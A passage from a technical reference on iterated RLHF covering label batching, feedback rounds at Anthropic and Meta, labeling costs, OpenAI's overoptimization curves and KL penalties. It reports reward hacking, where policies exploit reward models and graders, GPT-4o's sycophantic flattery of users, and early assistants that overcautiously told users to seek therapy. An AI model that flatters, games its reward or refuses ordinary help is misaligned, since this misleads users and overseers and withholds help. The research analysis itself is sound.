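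A team can tell an outdated reward model from bad labels by having both labelers and researchers judge the same sample of the policy's current outputs. If the labelers disagree with the reward model much more than they did on earlier outputs, the reward model is probably out of date. If the labelers agree with the reward model but the researchers disagree with both, the labels are probably wrong, and the team should change the labelers' instructions, training or pay before buying more labels. Scale AI came close to this in 2019 by having workers relabel a small sample of the researchers' own examples every day. But repeating the same examples cannot show how labelers will judge new kinds of output that the policy produces later.

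Sometimes the reward model exaggerates a slight tendency in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers designed to expose biases toward surface features to test models trained to predict human preferences. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper proposes adding constructed pairs that penalize the unwanted feature, which targets the fault more directly than more ordinary comparisons would.

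### The case for batches

Ziegler and colleagues had three complaints about online data collection. The first was that labeling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together in one distributed system, which slowed software development and meant that a bug in any part could break the whole run.

Their second complaint was that experiments were hard to debug, because they couldn't easily change one part of the learning process while keeping the rest the same. To find a fault, they often had to switch to offline collection, for example to train a reward model on its own, and then switch back.

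The third was quality control. Even after Scale AI adapted its checks to the fast turnaround, the team struggled to keep label quality high over long periods and often discovered a decline only after a run had finished.

A bug introduced by a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored what labelers disliked. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had ended. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run, as Toyota's factory workers can halt production with an Andon cord. A rule that pauses training only when labels are missing would let such a run continue as long as people kept answering.

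"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommended collecting labels in batches instead, starting with a batch on the starting model's outputs. Labelers could take much longer over each batch, leaving time to check their work before any model trained on it. Engineers could test and improve the reward model separately. Because human labels are expensive, the dataset would stay small, so retraining the reward model from scratch on all the labels would take little compute. Batches also let a team use established active-learning methods to choose a varied and informative set of queries.

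The team didn't run the batched version. They cited a 2016 study of simulated dialogue in which online and batched training performed about equally well, but they based their own argument on engineering experience. Their offline runs didn't show what slower labeling could achieve either, because they had expected online collection to be crucial and so gathered even the offline labels under the same fast turnaround.

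Stiennon and colleagues later combined batches with several measures against wrong labels. They paid at least some labelers by the hour, which removed a reason to rush. In most batches, they also included comparisons between summaries from a fixed model and human-written ones to check whether labelers' standards were shifting. They found that the standards stayed roughly constant. The project also used larger models and started from policies already trained on human-written summaries, so its better results don't isolate the effect of batching.

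Collecting labels in batches has a drawback, because the policy trains for longer against each reward model. The 2019 program retrained its reward model 19 times in 2 million episodes, while a batched run of the same length would keep the first one throughout. That probably wouldn't have hurt results on the style tasks. On summarization, using only the first batch would be the same as the offline method, which did worse than online collection, so a team would need at least a second batch, on the trained policy's outputs, to benefit from newer labels.

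## Feedback in rounds at AI companies, and what it costs

Anthropic and Meta both trained early chatbots on human feedback collected in weekly rounds, so each new policy could learn from judgments of a recent policy's outputs. Their published accounts are the best sources on this practice at full scale.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked it for help with any task that could be done in text, and at each turn they picked the better of two answers. They made the first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons on answers from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. For another 52,000, an early reward model scored several answers to each message, usually 16, and the crowdworkers saw only high-scoring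 ones. The last 22,000 came from about five weeks in which Anthropic updated the reward model and policy roughly weekly and had the crowdworkers talk to the new policies.

In each round, Anthropic trained a new policy instead of continuing with the old one. No run had to stop halfway to wait for labels, and no round started from a policy that had learned to exploit the previous reward model. Anthropic had to decide when to start the next version rather than when to pause a run.

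The team adopted rounds because its reward models were less reliable at high scores. A reward model is well calibrated if labelers choose an answer 73% of the time when the model gives it a 73% chance of winning. On ordinary held-out comparisons, the helpfulness reward models were very well calibrated. But when the team looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a cutoff, accuracy was lower, and it fell further as the cutoff rose.

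Bai and colleagues give three reasons why the model was less accurate at comparing high-scoring answers. Good answers differ in subtler ways, the training data contained few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Similar scores predict that people will split almost evenly between the two answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model would be less accurate on these pairs. This test alone therefore doesn't prove that the scores were wrong.

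A second experiment provides better evidence. The team divided its comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. With larger reward models, the scores diverged later. The test could still miss errors shared by both models, since their training data came from the same crowdworkers.

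The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Anthropic set its weight at 0.001, and the policy typically stayed within 100 nats of its starting point, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 moves the predicted preference between two responses from 50% to about 52.5%. The team thought the penalty might be unnecessary and relied on new labels to keep the reward model accurate.

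New labels helped because the trained policies wrote the kind of answer the old data lacked. The final reward model scored answers higher in the second set of comparisons than in the first, and higher again in the weekly rounds. The answers also became harder to judge. The same reward model predicted 74% of labelers' choices in the first set, 70% in the second and 67% in the weekly rounds. Anthropic also worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the new data, so it showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

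### What the controlled comparison found

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained only on the earlier data. But the newer policies were trained on about 20% more data, with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained one policy on the 44,000 early comparisons and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the early data, the high-scoring answers and the weekly rounds. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

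This is good evidence that 44,000 labels are more useful when some of them are for better and more recent outputs. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates in particular, because a third of the mixture came from picking high-scoring answers, which doesn't require repeated reinforcement learning. The team also acknowledges that the crowdworkers had probably become more skilled by the later rounds. The experiment compared only one pair of training runs. Separating these effects would take many more, which is practical only with simulated labelers.

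The weekly rounds covered only helpfulness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into bad behavior and chose the *more harmful* answer, and the team reversed these choices for training. Some early policies then gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. These policies scored at the top of the range that the labels covered for harmlessness, but well inside the range for helpfulness.

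More labels of the same kind would not have solved this. Conversations moved toward worse answers, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request after the first turn. Anthropic partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have people choose the best answer in future. A new round of feedback adds information only about the behavior its instructions lead people to explore.

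### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta used the same approach with far more labels. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on its chatbot models, lists 14 weekly batches containing 1,418,091 comparisons for helpfulness and safety. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first seven batches supplied only a fifth of the total.

Meta's batches grew over time, whereas the label rate in the 2017 Atari experiments fell. The growth was even steeper than in Bewley and Lecue's rising schedule. It happened because more labelers joined the project and labelers became faster with practice, not because Meta was matching the batches to how much feedback the policy needed.

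Meta trained five successive versions of the policy from these labels, using nearly three batches per version on average. Because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the policy's outputs change, the team collected comparisons on the latest policies and updated the reward models before tuning each new version. The report cites earlier research for this risk but doesn't measure how much accuracy an old reward model would have lost.

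Labelers also rated how much better their chosen answer was. The helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices they rated "significantly better" but only 54.7%, barely above chance, of those they rated "negligibly better" or were unsure about. Near-ties taught the reward model less, and their share grew as the policies improved, so a label in the last batch was probably less informative than one in the first. Even so, the reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended.

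Repeated rounds also made the third version of Meta's model worse at some things, such as composing rhyming poems. Through the fourth version, Meta trained each policy by generating several answers per prompt and training on the one with the highest reward. The third version learned only from answers written by the second, and the problem arose because these skills had dropped out of its training examples, not because of the labels. Meta fixed it by also training later versions on the best answers from all earlier ones.

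The next batch of labels also served as a check on the last update. Meta had the old and new policies answer the same new prompts, so labelers compared the two versions while producing ordinary training data. This could catch a decline without extra labeling, but only after a week. The team also scored its policies with a separate reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that they were exploiting the main one. The team suggested that the regular updates might be the reason, but it had no run without those updates for comparison.

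### What companies have handed to automatic graders

Newer models need human labels for less of their training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers check mathematics and code automatically, for example against a known answer. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which list explicit criteria for a good answer. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the results are combined into a reward.

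These graders respond immediately, so they can judge every output in a training run. However, they can make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit, much as it exploits a reward model. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, identifies grader errors as a route to reward hacking. To choose a grader for medical questions, it compared five candidates' judgments of 40 answers with the majority view of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, so AI models replaced people even in checking the grader. Such a check can find a grader that is worse than the leading models, but not a mistake that all of those models make.

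It is harder to establish how many rounds of human feedback current models go through. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training after the model's general training on text. That pace, about one update every ten weeks, gives some indication of how often feedback is collected, although an update may use several batches of labels or no new ones.

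Companies still pay people to judge answers. According to Lambert, professional workers produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and the other main jobs for people are writing prompts and creating tasks at the limit of what models can do.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of what human feedback adds. Skywork AI built reward models from 26 million pairs of answers, nearly all of them labeled or filtered automatically. People fully checked fewer than 500,000. In a test on part of the data, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already labeled improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

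Labelers improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. The team found AI models more reliable than its own labelers on mathematics and code, where the labelers were often not experts.

Skywork ran eight iterations, but they differed from Anthropic's and Meta's rounds. The team looked for human-checked pairs that its reward model got wrong, then had language models label similar pairs. All the pairs came from public datasets, and no policy was training during the iterations. The method repairs a reward model's known weaknesses but could miss new ones that appear when a policy trains against it.

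### Prices, delivery times and the length of a round

Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human-labeled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label. Fewer than 20 people labeled the pairs over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Some of them were authors who received no extra pay, so a company that had to pay every labeler might spend more.

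For budgeting, the team assumes that a human label costs $0.50 and a label from a language model guided by human examples costs $0.05. A $50,000 budget would then buy 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 from language models.

Collecting conversations costs much more than having people check existing pairs. *Llama 2*, a post by Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, estimates the market price of Meta's preference data, but its figures range from $8 million to $25 million because a correction was incomplete. That would be very roughly $6 to $18 per comparison. Meta's labelers wrote their own prompts, and their conversations averaged nearly four turns.

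Labeling speeds vary far more than prices. The table shows how long a round of 20,000 labels would take at the pace of each of four projects, including Scale AI's work for OpenAI in 2019.

| Project | Pace of labeling | Time for 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2,000 to 3,000 a week | 7 to 10 weeks |
| Anthropic's weekly rounds | about 4,400 a week | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Llama 2's last batch | 249,356 a week | about half a day |
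| Scale AI in 2019 | about 5,000 an hour | 4 hours |

The labels would cost $10,000 at $0.50 each. Doubling the price would add $10,000, a small amount compared with the cost of training a large model. Going from the fastest pace to the slowest would add about two months.

A large workforce doesn't remove the wait if labels arrive on a fixed schedule. Meta's labelers could have produced 20,000 comparisons in half a day, but Meta collected them in weekly batches. Reinforcement learning on the largest Llama 2 model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours. At that pace, a team could finish training in less than two days and then wait most of a week for the next labels. Paying more per label would not shorten the wait unless the vendor also agreed to deliver more often.

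Contracts make the schedule even more rigid. In Lambert's six-week example, the team spends the first weeks calibrating the work and expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. It hopes to see the model visibly improve by the fourth or fifth week. Such a contract allows six refreshes of the reward model in principle, but perhaps only three or four with labels good enough to be useful.

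Vendors book their workers far ahead, so the team can't easily postpone the later batches. If the training software isn't ready, labels keep arriving on outputs from a policy the team no longer trusts and may be out of date before anyone can use them. Lambert thinks companies probably waste millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a final model.

A vendor's calendar therefore often determines the length of a round before anyone has measured how quickly the reward model goes out of date. A team can work around this by reserving part of a contract for unplanned requests or keeping a few in-house labelers. Small in-house groups are slow, but a few hundred labels on the current policy's outputs may be enough to show whether the reward model's scores still match people's preferences. At Skywork's pace, 500 labels would take one or two days.

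### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

A team usually pays for demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate, before it buys comparisons, and this leaves less money for later rounds of feedback. Meta stopped after 27,540 demonstrations, when it found that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people had written, and moved its effort to comparisons. It ended up with about 50 comparisons for every demonstration.

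In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (September 2026) tested how much this split matters. They trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness. For each budget, mostly up to 15,000 examples, they allocated 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% to demonstrations and the rest to a second stage. In most experiments that stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model.

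Many splits worked about equally well. The researchers called a split near-optimal if its score was within a chosen percentage of the best one. With a 10% tolerance and a best score of 80, for example, any split that scored at least 72 would qualify. At a 10% tolerance, the near-optimal splits for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The near-optimal range was generally wider for larger models, and it also widened on the mathematics task when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons.

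To find a reasonable split at low cost, Wang and colleagues suggest trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family and taking the middle of the near-optimal range. In their tests, the split chosen this way came within 5% of the best score on a larger model 94.3% of the time.

A 10% loss could still be more than a team would gain from another round of labels. The study had only two stages, so it doesn't show how to distribute comparisons over several rounds. It does suggest that a team can move some money from demonstrations to later feedback without losing much, provided it avoids extreme splits.

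The researchers estimated that human labels cost $0.50 to $1.00 each and synthetic ones about $0.001. Computing cost between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per training example, so a human label cost over a thousand times as much as the computing for one example. But they used an inexpensive training method on small models. Reinforcement learning on a large model generates many outputs for every label, so idle or wasted computing would matter much more.

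### The GPT-4o update and free feedback from users

Companies that use ratings from their product's users don't have to pay for labels or wait for them. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. The GPT-4o update that April used these ratings as an additional reward.

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24, 2025 and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

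In its longer account, OpenAI says the ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believes that the ratings, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and didn't publish the weights of the different rewards or an experiment that removed only the ratings.

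The company had three main sources of evidence about the model's behavior before release:

- Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a small trial, called an A/B test, users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about a change in tone.

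OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the experts, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users favored flattery when their ratings were used in training, they would probably favor it in the test too, however many took part. The copied summaries of 2019 had likewise passed a final evaluation based on the same kind of human judgments as their training.

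The experts' judgment was less precise but more independent. Their doubts could have prompted a short delay and a few hundred comparisons to test for sycophancy, with raters told to judge whether an answer was honest as well as pleasant. The comparisons would have cost little, even at several dollars each. Instead, the problem became clear only after the full release.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's admission, in its first statement, that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect the effects of bad advice that a user follows the next day. Collecting ratings more often doesn't help, because some consequences take time to appear.

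OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planning an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

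## How far one reward model can be trusted: OpenAI's overoptimization curves

A team that schedules its feedback rounds around a vendor's calendar may train too long against each reward model or stop too soon. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimized against a single reward model before its true reward starts to fall. Their curve gives a formula for the peak and, under strong assumptions, for the value of another round of labels.

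### The curve and its peak

The policy in most of their experiments was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human demonstrations. The gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team held back a tenth of these for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained the policy against each proxy, with no KL penalty and no new labels, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. Gold scores are scaled so that zero is the starting policy's average and one unit is a standard deviation.

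The team measured distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so 16 nats is a distance of 4 and 64 nats is a distance of 8. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which means that $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the logarithm is natural, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) Dividing by $d$ gives the average gain per unit of distance, $\alpha - \beta \log d$, which drops by $0.69\beta$ every time the distance doubles.

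At the peak the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Putting $d^*$ into the formula gives a peak gain of $\beta d^*$. The gain falls to zero at a distance of $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the peak distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain reaches its peak of 1.79 at a distance of 4.5 (20 nats). It falls to 1.35 at a distance of 8, and at 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started.

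The formula also implies that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. At $x$ times the peak distance, the policy has $x(1 - \log x)$ of the peak gain, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. A run that stops at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the gain, while one that goes to twice the peak distance keeps 61% and takes about twice as long.

In principle, a team could predict the peak before reaching it. Because $R/d$ is a straight line in $\log d$, measuring the true reward at two distances is enough to find both constants. In the example, exact measurements at distances of 2 and 3 would put the peak at 4.5. If the second measurement came out 5% too high, the predicted peak would move to 6.5, but a policy trained to that distance would still have about 91% of the peak gain. A fitted curve alone can't guarantee a good stopping point, because the curve itself may be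 wrong.

The evidence for the curve is stronger for best-of-$n$, another way of using a reward model, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. With this method, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from results with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They tested the reinforcement learning formula only by fitting it to the early part of curves they had already seen and checking it against the rest. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach its peak, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

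The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy with $n = 10$ picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$ it picked a description of a tornado, whose proxy score was almost four times as high but whose gold score was −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$ it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, though few people would rate it above the sponge. A team that checked only a few prompts could easily misjudge the trend.

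### The same pattern without a learned reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. When the training settings allowed a lot of movement, most runs did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse.

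Rafailov and colleagues explain that many policies fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, including some that favor outputs nobody compared. The problem was mildest for the largest model trained with IPO, which showed little or no decline. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao's team had found for best-of-$n$. The choice between them affects how often to ask for labels.

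Training with rubrics can produce the same rise and fall. In a medical run from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science run, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

Not every imperfect proxy leads to a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists other outcomes, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, and picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. A gap between the proxy and true rewards is therefore not enough reason to pause. The decision should depend on whether the errors favor the kinds of output that training makes more common.

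### How more labels and larger reward models move the peak

Larger reward models let the policy go further. Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects because it appears in an exponent. In the example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3, or from 20 to 106 nats, and raises the peak gain from 1.79 to 3.09. A somewhat better reward model could therefore delay the next request for labels by a long time.

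A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, though it gained less because it started out better. The experiment compared only two sizes, but if policy size generally made little difference to the timing of the peak, a team could measure the curve on a small policy and use it to plan the rounds for a large one.

More labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the curves' constants did not change with the amount of data in any simple way. Below about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 labels lowered the loss only to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684 with no change in the gold score. One pass through 8,000 labels, which is the same amount of training as four passes through 2,000, lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially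 better gold scores.

This threshold may not apply to newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A single smooth curve fitted the whole range, so a flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons is unlikely.

In OpenAI's experiments, the highest gold score a policy could reach rose slowly with more comparisons. It grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to this, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only 12%. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but $\sqrt{M}$ and a straight line fitted far worse. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the simulated labeler's labels.

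Aouad and colleagues prove a matching limit in a simplified model where answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the labels give no information about the rest. Even someone who knew the exact quality of $N$ random answers and picked the best could expect to beat the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. They conclude that the KL divergence a team allows should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more nats. They tested this with best-of-$n$ and with a calculation that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning, but trained no policies, so the number of nats may not carry over to real runs.

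The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about which answers are good. That assumption fits a single batch collected before training. In later rounds, people compare answers from a policy that has already improved, so the limit doesn't apply to those rounds, and the paper leaves this case open.

### What more rounds are worth

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of $d/k$ and gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

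$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra rounds add a total of $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, $0.69\beta d$. They don't change the $\alpha$ term. Gao's team links $\alpha$ to random noise in the scores and $\beta$ mostly to unfamiliar outputs, so new rounds should help with unfamiliar outputs but not with noise.

The formula rests on assumptions the team had not tested. One is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, meaning each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first was for the original one. Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise, since its reward model predicted labelers' choices less accurately as the answers improved. If later reward models are worse, later rounds will improve the policy less than the formula implies.

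Another assumption is that distances add up. Two rounds that each cover a distance of 4 (16 nats) would then take the policy to a distance of 8, which is 64 nats from the start rather than 32. This is plausible if each round continues from the last policy, but it fails if every round restarts from the original policy, as at Anthropic and in the most robust version tested in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). Gains in that version flattened after about three rounds.

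The formula must also fail for very short rounds. The slope of the curve becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, so dividing the same distance into ever more rounds would produce unlimited reward. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ removes this problem and caps the total at $\alpha d$, but that version predicted results at larger distances much less accurately. Gao's team expected there to be a minimum useful distance but did not measure it.

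### Adding the price of a round

Gao's formula has no costs in it, so more rounds always look better. The calculation in this subsection is this reference's own. Let $C$ be the price of a round, including labels, waiting time and retraining, in the same units as the reward. A team that would pay \$50,000 for one unit of true reward and spends \$40,000 on each round has a $C$ of 0.8. The net value of $k$ rounds is

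$$V(k) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k) - kC$$

Its slope with respect to $k$ is $\beta d/k - C$, which is zero at

$$k = \frac{\beta d}{C}$$

The team should therefore pause every $d/k = C/\beta$ units of distance. Rounds should be longer when labels are expensive and shorter when the reward model goes bad quickly (a high $\beta$). With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$, $d = 8$ and $C = 0.8$, the best number of rounds is four, with a pause after every 2 units of distance.

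| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.56 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.86 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.78 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 6.50 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 8.00 | 1.60 |

Three or five rounds work nearly as well as four, so a rough estimate of the price is enough to choose the number of rounds. The big mistakes are using only one round, or ignoring the price and using many.

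A round is worth its cost only if $C$ is below $\beta d^*$. At the best spacing, each round's net gain is $C \log(\beta d^*/C)$, which is positive only below that limit. The limit is the peak of the original curve, which is the most that any one reward model can gain. In the example it is 1.79, and if a round cost more than that, even the first would be a net loss.

The advice depends on the shape of the curve at short distances, where the evidence is weakest. The quadratic form fitted Rafailov's results about as well as the logarithmic one, but it makes the best number of rounds $d\sqrt{\beta/C}$, so halving the price $C$ would justify 41% more rounds instead of twice as many. The calculation also assumes a fixed total distance. If the coefficients stay constant, every worthwhile round brings the same gain as the last and there is never a reason to finish, so a team would have to re-estimate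 them during training.

### A KL penalty as a substitute for new labels

A team that can't run another round of human feedback can limit how far the policy moves instead. Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A strong penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, so the proxy became more misleading.

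If the penalty works only in this way, it can keep a policy at its peak but cannot raise the peak. In the example, a single round held at a distance of 4.5 would score 1.79 before cost and 0.99 after. The four-round schedule, which scores 2.58 after cost, is more fairly compared with that round than with a single run that continues to a distance of 8. If each round costs 1.5, most of the advantage disappears. The best whole number of rounds is then two, which score 0.56 after cost, against 0.29 for one round stopped at its peak.

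Gao's team warned that the result might depend on their training settings, and newer experiments contradict it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots of three sizes, all with early stopping, and found that adding a KL penalty still helped. With the penalty, the largest chatbot (3 billion parameters) won 52.8% of comparisons against reference answers, versus 44.2% without it.

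Resetting the penalty's reference to the current policy at intervals gave better results on Reddit summaries. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no fixed penalty matched at any strength. Three of the four models tested improved, and one stayed about the same. In theory, several resets aim at the same final policy as one weaker penalty, so the benefit must come from the path that training takes. The researchers found that if training continued after the proxy reward had leveled off, the policy settled where small changes to it hardly affected the score, and the reward model was more accurate there. The method uses extra computing to get more out of the same labels. Its results also show that two policies at the same distance can differ in quality, so distance alone is an imperfect signal for when to pause.

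*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found that a penalty helped greatly with an ordinary reward model, but the penalty became unnecessary once the researchers retrained the model to score unfamiliar answers cautiously.

In some cases a penalty would not protect the policy at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying close to its starting point and being no more useful than before. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which a penalty can work, but future sources of reward may differ.

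Whether projects use the penalty now depends on the kind of reward. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls it the main tool against overoptimization in RLHF, but several recent projects that use rules to reward correct answers have dropped it because it slows learning.

A team can also improve the reward model by reusing old labels instead of collecting new ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) refitted the reward model during training, giving more weight to old pairs of responses that the current policy was relatively likely to write. With two refits, a 1-billion-parameter model won 73.6% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, against 62.9% for ordinary training. Varying the strength of an ordinary KL penalty did not close the gap.

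However, most of that improvement may have come from updating the penalty's reference policy rather than from the reward model. In a separate test with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% and the full method won 71.7%. Training with a more recent reference policy but the original reward model won 67.5%. The reweighting was also very slight, since a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more.

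The same paper argues that even unlimited labels on the first policy's outputs would not solve the problem. A reward model can't represent human judgment perfectly, so any fit will have some errors, and the fit that works best on the first policy's outputs is generally not the best for a later policy. Reweighting the old labels shifts the errors toward outputs that matter less, but it works poorly when few of those labels cover outputs like the current ones. The team then needs people to judge new outputs.

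## Four rounds of feedback compared in simulation

Gao's team estimated the value of extra rounds from a formula but never ran more than one. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, also with a simulated labeler. New labels made the reward model more reliable in each round. But when training continued from a policy that had overoptimized, the policy often failed to recover, while policies that started again from the original model kept improving.

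### The experiment

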